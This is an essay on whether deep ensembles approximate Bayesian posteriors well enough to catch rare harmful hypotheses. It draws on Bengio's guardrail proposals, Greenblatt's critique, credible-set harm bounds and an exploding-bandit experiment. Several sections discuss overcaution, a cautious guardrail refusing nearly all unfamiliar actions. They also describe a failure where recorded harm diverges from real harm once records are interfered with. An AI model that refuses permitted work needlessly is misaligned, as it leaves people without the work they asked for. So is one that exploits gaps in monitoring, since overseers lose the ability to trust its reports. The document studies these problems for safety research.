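# How well ensembles approximate full Bayesian predictions, especially for low-probability hypotheses

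## Ensembles, posteriors and why a rare hypothesis can matter

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data, whose predictions are usually averaged. The average tends to be more accurate than a single network, and disagreement among the networks is a sign that the data don't settle the answer. Practitioners also use ensembles as a less computationally demanding substitute for a full Bayesian prediction, which would weight every explanation of the data by its credibility. This often works well for everyday predictions, but it is much less clear that it works when the explanation that matters is an unlikely one, such as one that implies a planned action would do serious harm. AI safety researchers have debated that case since 2024.

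### Hypotheses and posterior mass

A hypothesis here is one possible account of how the data arise. It can be an explicit theory or one setting of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Either way, it assigns a probability to every outcome.

Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior probability p(h) for each hypothesis h, its plausibility before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(D | h) is the probability that h gave to the data D that actually turned up. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis, and dividing by the total so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior:

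p(h | D) = p(h) p(D | h) / Σₖ p(k) p(D | k), where k runs over all the hypotheses

The share that a hypothesis holds is its posterior mass. To predict an outcome y for a new input x, one takes the prediction of every hypothesis and averages them in proportion to posterior mass. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) p(h | D)

Network weights vary continuously, so for them an integral replaces the sum. Nothing else changes.

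Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a pressure vessel will burst at a higher operating pressure. The weld may be sound, worn or cracked, and an ultrasound scan found no flaws. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a clean scan | Posterior mass | Harm probability (burst) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound weld | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.9000 | 0.001 | 0.00090 |
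| Worn weld | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.0875 | 0.004 | 0.00035 |
| Cracked weld | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.800 | 0.01000 |

The last column sums to 0.01125, so the posterior predictive probability of a burst is about 1.1%. The cracked-weld hypothesis has only 1.25% of the posterior mass but accounts for about 89% of the risk. An engineer who dropped it as negligible and rescaled the probabilities of the other two hypotheses to sum to one would report a risk of 0.13%.

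Most low-probability hypotheses have little effect on predictions. If a hypothesis has posterior mass ε, dropping it and rescaling the rest changes any predicted probability by at most ε, and by far less when its predictions resemble those of the other hypotheses. A photo classifier can lose many 1% hypotheses without anyone noticing. The loss matters when an outcome is so harmful that the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of it would change what a sensible person does.

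### Uncertain hypotheses and uncertain outcomes

The 1.1% combines two kinds of uncertainty. The engineer does not know which hypothesis is right, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Even a cracked weld would survive one time in five, and researchers call this remaining randomness within a hypothesis aleatoric uncertainty. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible given the observation model. They also warn that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features the model receives.

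The vessel illustrates reducible uncertainty. If a second scan also shows no crack, and its errors are independent of the first scan's, the posterior mass of the cracked weld falls to 0.14% and the probability of a burst to 0.24%. At a different plant, engineers might understand the vessels thoroughly, and the chance of a burst might be 1.1% under a single well-supported hypothesis. Another scan of the weld would not change that probability.

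A low-probability hypothesis differs from a low-probability outcome, although the predicted risk is 1.1% at both plants. In the second plant only the outcome is rare, so one well-trained network could predict the risk correctly. In the first plant, a network that had settled on the sound or the worn weld would predict 0.1% or 0.4%, however well it had learned that hypothesis. The plants also differ when the action is repeated on a thousand vessels. The second plant should have about eleven bursts. If the first plant's vessels all share one weld condition, it will nearly always have a handful of bursts at most, but one time in eighty it will have about 800.

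### The deep ensemble recipe

The standard recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell at DeepMind. Each network outputs a probability distribution instead of a single answer and trains on a proper scoring rule, an objective whose expected score is best when the network gives the true probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers is a proper scoring rule. The M networks start from different random weights and train independently, each with the data shuffled differently. The recommended default is M = 5. An optional step, adversarial training, adds slightly perturbed copies of the inputs to smooth the predictions.

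Every ensemble member trains on the whole dataset. Older ensemble methods often made the models differ by giving each one a bootstrap sample, a random redraw of the data with repeats. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on these samples made their networks worse. Random initial weights and random data order produced enough variety.

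For classification the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θₘ)

where θₘ stands for the weights of member m. For a numerical quantity, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is then the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic. The second part, though, measures only how far the trained members disagree. If all five members of an ensemble settle on a sound weld, the disagreement is close to zero, and the cracked weld has left no trace in either number.

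The ensemble's formula has the same form as the posterior predictive, but it gives M hypotheses a weight of 1/M each and every other hypothesis a weight of zero. Equal weights would be exactly right if the members were random draws from the posterior, because each hypothesis would then appear in proportion to its posterior probability. A hypothesis with 1.25% of the mass, for example, would appear about once in every eighty members. Statisticians call this simple Monte Carlo, and with enough draws the average approaches the posterior predictive.

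Nothing in the method makes the ensemble members random draws from the posterior, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis in the class is true and weights each by its probability of being the true one, whereas an ensemble combines several models into a stronger one and so can do better when none of them is true. They wanted good calibration (predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies) and higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, neither of which requires keeping track of a hypothesis with a probability of 1%.

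Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, rejected the "non-Bayesian" label for deep ensembles. Separately trained networks usually end in different basins, which are regions of weight space that each lead to their own low-loss solution. Networks from different basins make different predictions, so a few of them can approximate the posterior predictive better than many samples from a single basin. Wilson and Izmailov add that the members need not be posterior samples. They argue that with a budget of perhaps 10 to 100 networks, one would not want exact samples, because some would land on redundant or low-density points.

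That is good advice for someone who wants the posterior average on ordinary inputs. It is less useful to the engineer with the vessel, because by the same standard an ensemble member that represents a hypothesis with 1.25% of the posterior mass is nearly wasted. An ensemble can closely match the posterior predictive on typical questions and still omit the only hypothesis that matters for the engineer's question.

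Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, though they note that the method lacks the formal sampling justification of traditional Bayesian approaches. They report that ensembles of five members remain common, and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Those returns are measured in average benchmark performance, which a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior mass hardly affects.

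### How the question reached AI safety

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a design for AI systems that would use the posterior directly. Bengio argued that ordinary training tends to settle on one hypothesis and ignore others that fit the data equally well, because the training objective doesn't penalise this. The resulting system can be confidently wrong, possibly about whether an action would kill people. The proposed AI would instead represent a whole distribution over hypotheses, with a prior that favours short descriptions. It would refuse an action if the joint probability of any hypothesis and major harm, meaning the hypothesis's posterior mass times its harm probability, exceeded a threshold. The last column of the vessel table gives this product, and a threshold of 0.005 would stop the pressure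 increase because of the cracked weld alone. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over so large a space, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the probabilities, an approach called amortised inference, and would expect the estimates to improve with more computing power. Bengio's main worry was that the approximation might leave out a plausible hypothesis, since wrongly including one would only make the system too cautious.

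Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that a fuller Bayesian treatment would add much to an ordinary ensemble. Greenblatt argued that if the random starting weights are treated as the prior, and the starts that lead to good performance in training as the posterior, then training N networks from N random starts is very nearly the same as drawing N samples from that posterior. A fuller posterior could do better only if the decision depended on predictions with so little probability that no reasonably sized ensemble would contain them. Greenblatt granted that an ensemble of N networks cannot reliably estimate probabilities much below 1/N, but expected other problems to arise first, such as a system so cautious that it never acts. In Greenblatt's view, the harder problem is finding out whether a given hypothesis implies harm when all we have is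 a large network whose internal workings nobody can read.

Bengio's and Greenblatt's positions are closer than they look. Bengio's post defines plausible hypotheses as those with high posterior probability, and if Greenblatt is right about training, even a small ensemble should usually contain any single hypothesis with a large share of that probability. The dispute is now over low-probability hypotheses. One reply to Greenblatt was that a usable posterior would let the user choose how probable a hypothesis must be before a warning based on it counts, and vary that threshold by action. An ensemble of five networks allows very little choice of threshold.

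The argument resumed in the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a related proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A sceptic asked why five samples from a posterior should help if five trained networks do not, and whether a million samples were really needed. A defender of the Bayesian approach conceded that, under the prior implicit in neural networks, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a large ensemble. But the defender said the ensemble might have to be extremely large, and an explicitly Bayesian method might achieve the same result with far fewer resources, or make it easier to reason about events with very small posterior probability. The defender called these benefits speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm to analyse.

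They also disagreed about out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The defender pointed to networks that learn an accidental pattern, such as a tank classifier that learns to tell day from night, and said that ensembles do not help much in practice. The sceptic replied that a posterior under the same prior would be full of networks with the same flaw. That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, and it means that computing the posterior more exactly would not fix a bad prior.

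 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already cautioned that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee of robustness under such a shift.

Bengio has since developed the proposal in several papers, including *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), and continues the work as scientific director of LawZero. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that it is true. Its training objective reaches its minimum at the Bayesian answer. The predictor would also put a confidence interval around each probability, so that it could reject questions on which its estimate is unreliable. Its first use would be as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems, where a missing hypothesis could let a harmful action through.

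Someone who has to choose between an ensemble and something more elaborate can take the points of disagreement as a list of things to settle:

- Does the decision depend on the average harm probability, or on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible? An ensemble may serve for one and fail for the other.
- How little posterior mass can a hypothesis have and still change the decision? For the vessel the answer was about 1%, and the answer largely determines how many members an ensemble needs.
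- Do separately trained networks turn up in proportion to posterior mass? Greenblatt's argument depends on it, while Wilson and Izmailov's case for ensembles does not.
- Could the harmful hypothesis turn up at all, given the architecture, the random starts and the training method? If it could not, adding members will not help.
- If the ensemble falls short, is it better to pay for a closer approximation of the posterior, or to search directly for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm?
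- What test, run before anyone relies on the ensemble, would reveal that such a hypothesis is missing?

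## Choosing between the average prediction and a cautious bound

Whether an ensemble is close enough to the posterior depends on which number it is used to estimate. The obvious choice is the average harm probability. Some safety researchers prefer the harm probability under the worst hypothesis that is still plausible, which can be more than eighty times higher on the same evidence.

Take a water utility that is considering a software update for its pump controllers. The harm is that the pumps stop. The evidence leaves three hypotheses, again with invented numbers:

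| Hypothesis | Posterior mass | Harm probability | Mass × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Minor clash | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Hidden fault | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

### What each number is good for

The posterior predictive harm probability, 0.0108, is the sum of the last column and the right number for weighing harms against benefits. If a stoppage is L times as bad as the update is good, the expected gain is proportional to 1 − 0.0108L, so the update is worth installing if L is below about 93. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes this approach to AI misuse and argues that thresholds should rest on expected harm.

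If the posterior masses are right, the average prediction is accurate over many decisions, and about 1.1% of updates like this one will stop the pumps. It can still be badly wrong about this particular update, because if the hidden fault is real, the true probability of harm is 0.9, which is 83 times the average.

A second option is the total posterior mass of the hypotheses that give harm a probability above some cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, only the hidden fault qualifies, so the mass is 0.01, which is the chance that a thorough inspection would find a serious problem. If the inspection ruled the fault out, the average would fall from 1.08% to 0.18%, so the utility can work out whether the inspection is worth its price. But the mass is a poor measure of the risk from hypotheses below the cut-off. If the minor clash had a harm probability of 0.4, the mass would still be 0.01, while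 the average would be 0.046.

The third option, a cautious bound, is the harm probability under the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. The bound is 0.9 if the hidden fault counts as plausible and 0.01 otherwise. Posterior mass only determines which hypotheses count as plausible, so a plausible hypothesis with 1% of the mass matters as much as one with 90%. This suits people who think some harms should not be traded off against other outcomes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable.

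If the utility used the cautious bound of 0.9 in the same cost–benefit sum, it would install the update only if L were below about 1.1. The average and the bound therefore lead to different decisions when L is between 1.1 and 93. Above 93, the average rejects the update too, so the severity of a harm isn't in itself a reason to prefer the bound. A better reason is distrust of the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses. An engineer who can defend the claim that a hidden fault is plausible, but not the claim that its probability is 1% rather than 0.1%, can work with a cautious bound more easily than with an average.

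An ensemble can produce all three numbers, as the mean of its members' harm probabilities, the share of members above the cut-off, and the highest value among the members. All three will be wrong if no member represents the hidden fault. The mean would then be around 0.0018, and the utility would install the update for any L up to about 550. The highest value would be at most 0.01, because taking the maximum guards only against hypotheses that the ensemble includes.

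### How the cautious bounds work

The main theoretical results come from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm predictions is like taking a vote, which gives the wrong answer if the correct member is in the minority. The committee's highest harm prediction can't be lower than the correct member's. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the paper looks for ways to use the most pessimistic one without letting absurd hypotheses block actions.

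Its simplest result, Proposition 3.3, assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It also assumes a countable set of hypotheses that all predict different data, including the true hypothesis, which has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true hypothesis's posterior mass tends to 1 as data accumulate. The bound is the harm probability given by the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior mass and harm probability. Once the true hypothesis has more mass than any rival, a rival can match or exceed its product only by giving a higher harm probability, so the bound is at least as high as the true harm probability.

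For the pump update, the hidden fault has the largest product, 0.009, so the bound is 0.9. If the update is compatible, 0.9 is a large overestimate but still a valid upper bound.

The proposition does not specify how much data is needed to reach that point. Suppose the hidden fault is real but has a mass of only 0.001, and the minor clash has 0.099. The minor clash now has the largest product, so the rule gives 0.01 when the true value is 0.9. The average is no better, at 0.0028, but it fell gradually as the mass of the hidden fault shrank, while the bound dropped from 0.9 to 0.01 in a single step.

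Independence is also a poor assumption for an AI agent, whose actions affect what it observes next. For dependent data, the paper starts from Proposition 4.2. For any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis has at least a 1 − δ chance of never dropping below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that this posterior never drops below 1%.

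The proof uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior probability. When that hypothesis generates the data, the inverse is not expected to rise from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that buyers cannot expect to profit from, which has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty times what they paid. Likewise, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis has at most a one in twenty chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value. This limit holds over the whole sequence of observations, so an agent can rely on it at every decision without correcting for repeated use.

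Proposition 4.5 turns this into a bound on harm. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior mass and keeps each one whose mass is at least a fraction α of the combined mass of itself and everything ranked above it. The hypotheses that pass form a credible set, and the bound is the highest harm probability in the set. In the pump example:

- At α = 0.05, the minor clash needs a mass of 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 and has 0.09, so it stays. The hidden fault needs 0.05 and has 0.01, so it drops out. The bound is 0.01.
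- At α = 0.005, the hidden fault needs only 0.005. It stays, and the bound is 0.9.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, the bound is guaranteed to hold at every step and for every action with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.2, α = 0.005 would give a confidence of just under 97.5%, and α = 0.05 just under 75%. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so in practice the user has to guess a lower limit for its prior.

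When there are many hypotheses, α may have to be very small. With a thousand equally likely ones, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. The weights of a neural network vary continuously, so any single setting has a prior of zero and no α works. One would first have to group the settings into a countable number of hypotheses, for instance by treating networks with nearly identical predictions as a single hypothesis.

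The paper also gives a weaker bound for dependent data that doesn't require the credible set. This bound is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior mass and the harm probability it predicts, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 0.2, the bound for the pump update is 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9. With a prior of 0.01, it is 18, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer the credible set, but warn that it is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

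Some systems don't weight hypotheses by their posterior probability. *CIVeX* (2026), a method for checking the actions of language-model agents, starts from a list of candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. It allows an action only if the action looks beneficial under every graph on the list, after allowing for statistical error. This caps the probability of carrying out a harmful action if the true graph is on the list. Which graphs are plausible must therefore be decided when the list is drawn up.

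### Why the true hypothesis can have little mass

With enough independent data, the true hypothesis ends up with most of the mass, and an average, or an ensemble of modest size, is then adequate. But this can take a lot of data when hypotheses make similar predictions. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the ratio between the true hypothesis's mass and a rival's grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation, which measures how differently the two predict the data. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a warning light a 2% chance of coming on each day, and its rival gives it a 1% chance. The logarithm then grows by about 0.004 per day. If the true hypothesis starts with 1% of the mass and the rival with 99%, it takes about 1,200 days for their masses to become equal.

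With dependent data, an unlucky early observation can permanently lower the true hypothesis's posterior probability. The paper gives an example with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation. The false one assigns probability 1 to the outcome 1, and the true one assigns it probability δ. Both predict fair coin flips from then on. If δ and the true hypothesis's prior are both 0.1, there is a one in ten chance that the first observation is a 1, which leaves a decision-maker with a posterior of about 0.011 on the truth. Further data can't change that posterior, because both hypotheses predict the later observations equally well.

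An early version of the paper describes a case closer to AI safety. One hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records show harm. As long as the recording works, the two agree on every observation, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Their predictions differ only when something interferes with the records, which is when it matters which hypothesis is right. In the pump example, this would happen if an update stopped a pump and also broke the sensor that reports stoppages.

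All of this assumes that the set of hypotheses includes the true one. Otherwise the posterior can behave erratically even in the long run. In another of the paper's examples, a fair coin generates the data, but the only hypotheses are a fixed bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one bias and near-certainty in the other, and a bound that depends on it swings too.

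### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a bandit problem, a standard exercise in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, with unknown rewards. There were 10 arms, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden vector determined which features were rewarded. An arm's mean reward was the number of rewarded features it had, and each reward also included random noise with a variance of 1. The agent knew the features but not the vector. It began with equal belief in all 1,024 possible vectors and made an exact Bayesian update after each reward. It picked arms at random, favoring those with higher expected rewards.

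The bandit exploded and killed the agent whenever a single reward exceeded the mean reward of the best arm. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps. The best arm was therefore also the most dangerous, with a harm probability of 0.5 on each pull. Because the means were whole numbers, the next possible harm probabilities were 0.16 for an arm one point below the best, 0.023 for two points below and 0.0013 for three.

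At each step a guardrail removed any arm whose estimated harm probability exceeded a threshold C. If no arm was left, the episode ended. The paper compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm probability under the true vector | No deaths at small C, moderately frequent deaths at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | Average over all vectors | No deaths at small C; at larger C, slightly more deaths and somewhat less reward than cheating |
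| Largest product | Harm probability of the vector with the largest mass × harm | About as conservative as the credible set with low α |
| Credible set | Highest harm probability in the set | Depends strongly on α |

Even a guardrail with perfect knowledge allows many deaths at C = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each step and risk accumulates over an episode. The paper points out that an agent that took a 10% risk at all 25 steps would die 93% of the time. An agent that always chose an arm two points below the best, with a 2.3% risk per step, would still die in about 44% of episodes. The right threshold for a single action therefore depends on how often the system will act.

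With α close to 1, the credible set held little more than the single most probable vector, so the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent tended to die early with little reward. With α close to 0, the set was large, and at least one vector in it nearly always predicted an explosion. The agent rarely died but also earned little reward, even at a generous C. At intermediate values of α, the credible set performed much like the average prediction.

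That is a good result for the average, but the experiment's conditions favored it. The researchers drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and the agent computed its posterior exactly. Under those conditions the average is calibrated by construction. A cautious bound is meant for cases where the prior is doubtful or the approximation is poor. The experiment had neither problem, and it did not include an ensemble. Each vector had a prior of about 0.001, so Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee for an α above that, though larger settings may still work well in this bandit.

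A follow-up experiment tested the bound itself with an agent that chose arms uniformly at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. At large α, the bound was valid much more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly because of the less dangerous arms. For the most dangerous arm, the bound at large α usually underestimated the true harm probability of 0.5. A guardrail can therefore use a bound that is valid for most actions but still underestimates the harm from the most dangerous ones.

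### Would a cautious system ever act?

The low-α results in the bandit illustrate Greenblatt's worry that a system could be too cautious to act. Greenblatt's example was a hypothesis that predicts harm whenever humans would not understand the situation. This hypothesis is simple to state, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses won't give it negligible probability. If the training data cover only situations that people understood, it predicts the data as well as the true hypothesis does, so the data never count against it.

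Suppose the confusion hypothesis in the pump example has 2% of the mass, with the other three hypotheses scaled down to fit, and predicts a certain stoppage after any update the engineers can't follow. They can't follow the original update or a second, harmless one, which has a harm probability of 0.001 under all the ordinary hypotheses. The average prediction is 0.031 for the original update and 0.021 for the harmless one. Both averages have risen by about two percentage points, which is enough to block everything unfamiliar at a threshold of 1%, but the more dangerous update still has the higher average. If the credible set includes the confusion hypothesis, the cautious bound is 1 for both updates and no longer distinguishes between them.

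If people investigate actions that confused them at the time and find no harm, they can rule out any hypothesis that predicted certain harm. A milder version, which predicts harm in 10% of confusing cases, would fall from 2% to 0.1% of the probability mass after about 29 harmless ones. But such investigations can't count against a version in which harm occurs and the investigators miss it, which survives for the same reason as the hypothesis about faulty records.

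#### Adjusting the threshold

One reply to Greenblatt proposed letting users vary the threshold by action. With that option, the utility might use a loose threshold for a change to its website and a strict one for the pumps.

This works when the well-founded warnings have more mass than the spurious ones. In the extended pump example, the hidden fault has only 0.98% of the mass and the confusion hypothesis has 2%, so any α that admits the hidden fault also admits the confusion hypothesis. Raising α until the system will act on unfamiliar updates removes the warning that the utility wanted. Telling the two hypotheses apart requires a better prior or some evidence about confusing cases, which changing α does not provide.

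#### Deferring to people

A cautious system can also hand the decision to someone else. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent that does this. At each step, the agent takes its most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of its posterior, then looks for the policy with the best worst case among them. In the original pump example, β = 0.95 would leave out the hidden fault and β = 0.995 would include it. The agent defers to a mentor, such as a human expert, if every policy has a worst case of zero. It may also defer if the mentor would do much better under a model drawn at random from its posterior.

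Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause a given kind of event for the first time, even if its designers never thought of that event. The proof relies on a close relative of the confusion hypothesis, a model that agrees with the truth until the unprecedented event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the ratio of this model's mass to the truth's stays fixed. This persistence makes Cohen and Hutter's agent safe, and the mentor prevents the paralysis that Greenblatt attributed to it.

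The results are asymptotic and don't bound how long the agent may need its mentor. The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies deferral without a posterior. It shows that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But the agent's total shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero if an action the mentor considers safe is about as safe in similar situations, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for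 Help* (2025) builds on this with an agent that acts as usual in familiar states and asks for help elsewhere.

In both lines of work, the mentor chooses the action rather than just approving the agent's choice. This matters for the confusion hypothesis, which concerns cases that people can't judge. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions unaided. Engineers are fairly safe if they defer the update and keep running software they know, but asking them to sign off an update they don't understand adds very little protection.

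#### Accepting frequent refusals

Perhaps an AI system that often declines is acceptable. It could still suggest experiments or help design better systems, and nobody has to put it in charge of emergencies. But if it declined nearly everything, its operators would be tempted to loosen the threshold step by step until it became useful, and they could not tell which step removed the protection.

Refusing can also cause harm, for example if it leaves a security hole in the pumps' current software. A guardrail that counts only the harm from acting will be biased towards doing nothing. One remedy is to compare the harm from acting with the harm from refusing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that does this by measuring how much an action raises the predicted odds of harm compared with abstaining.

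#### Limiting overcaution

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is whether one can avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a blog post about the paper, Bengio calls this goal "moderate overcautiousness". Their theorems limit only underestimation, so a bound of 1 on the probability of harm for every action would satisfy all of them.

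A low cautious bound is good evidence that an action is safe if the credible set contains the truth, because every hypothesis in the set then assigns a low probability to harm. Without a lower bound as well, a high value could mean that the action is dangerous, or only that nobody has tried it before. For the utility, a bound of 0.9 is a reason to find out which hypothesis produced it and whether an inspection could rule that hypothesis out.

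## How many members a given probability requires

When five networks all predict that an action is safe, hypotheses with more than 40% of the posterior mass could still predict disaster. This is possible even if each network is one hypothesis drawn independently from the exact posterior. What the networks' agreement shows also depends on whether trained networks are fair samples of the posterior, which is a separate and harder question.

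### The chance of missing a hypothesis

If a hypothesis has posterior mass p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probability that all N of them miss it is

(1 − p)^N

The hypothesis that the pressure vessel had a cracked weld had a probability of 0.0125, so it appears once in eighty draws on average. Some ensembles of eighty contain it two or three times, and 37% don't contain it at all. Of ensembles of five, 94% don't contain it.

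To keep the chance of missing a hypothesis with probability p at or below 5%, the number of members N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. This means 239 members for the cracked-weld hypothesis and 299 for a hypothesis with a probability of 1%.

The same formula works for a group of hypotheses, with p as their combined mass. If fifty slightly different hypotheses each have 0.1% of the mass and all predict a burst, together they have 5%, and an ensemble of 59 members will include at least one of them 95% of the time. For neural networks, the formula is useful only for groups, since a single exact setting of the weights has no mass.

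### When no member predicts harm

In practice the user doesn't know p. The user sees N members, none of which predicts harm, and wants to know how much mass the harmful hypotheses could still have. If they had mass p, the chance of seeing none of them would be (1 − p)^N. The usual statistical procedure rejects every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit on the unseen mass:

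u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Members N | Chance of missing a 1% hypothesis | 95% upper limit on unseen mass | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.451 | 0.547 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.259 | 0.387 |
| 30 | 0.740 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.030 | 0.122 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The 95% means that if the harmful hypotheses had more mass than u, fewer than one ensemble in twenty would contain none of them. Concluding that the mass is below u with 95% probability would also require a prior for the mass.

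Doctors use the same limit for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a note for surgeons, gives it as 3/n for more than 30 patients. This approximation is poor for typical ensembles, giving 0.6 instead of 0.45 at N = 5. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) interpret it to mean that after n patients without an event, three events among another n patients would be quite possible. Likewise, if a hundred members all predict safety, three in a second hundred could still predict harm.

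### Where the 1/N limit comes from

Greenblatt, commenting on *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI*, a LessWrong repost of Bengio's essay, argued that Hoeffding's inequality gives fairly tight bounds on the Bayesian answer if the ensemble members are posterior samples. If all N members give a tiny probability of harm, Greenblatt wrote, one can rule out a Bayesian answer above roughly 1/N, but not one far below that.

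The familiar form of Hoeffding's inequality does not give that rate. It applies to the average of N independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that this average falls short of the true mean by x or more is at most exp(−2Nx²), and setting that to 0.05 gives a margin of

x = √(ln 20 / 2N)

The last column of the table lists these values. The margin shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many members. Reducing it to 1% takes about 15,000 members, compared with 299 for the zero-count limit.

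The gap arises because the Hoeffding interval in effect assumes a variance of 1/4, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains. This is the variance of a fair coin and the largest possible for a value between 0 and 1. If 1% of hypotheses give harm a probability of 1 and the rest give it a probability of 0, the variance is only 0.0099.

Greenblatt's attribution is defensible all the same, because there is a stronger version of the inequality. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, state it as follows. If the true mean is R, the chance that the observed average is t or lower, for any t below R, is at most exp(−N h), where

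h = t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R))

When every member gives zero, t = 0 and the first term vanishes, leaving h = −ln(1 − R). The bound is then (1 − R)^N, the same as the zero-count formula. The margin therefore shrinks at the fast rate only when almost no members predict harm. If ten members in a hundred predicted harm, it would again shrink roughly as 1/√N. For yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial calculation.

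If a hypothesis appears in none of N independent draws, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/N. A limit of 1/N would carry only about 63% confidence, because a hypothesis with probability 1/N has about a 37% chance of being absent from all N draws.

### Can better statistics help?

The empirical Bernstein bound, from *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009), improves on Hoeffding's bound for large samples by estimating the variance from the observed values instead of assuming it. But its margin includes a term, 7 ln(2/δ) / 3(N − 1) for a failure chance of δ, that remains even when all the values are identical. With δ = 0.05, the term is 2.15 for five members, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For a hundred members it is 0.087, nearly three times the zero-count limit.

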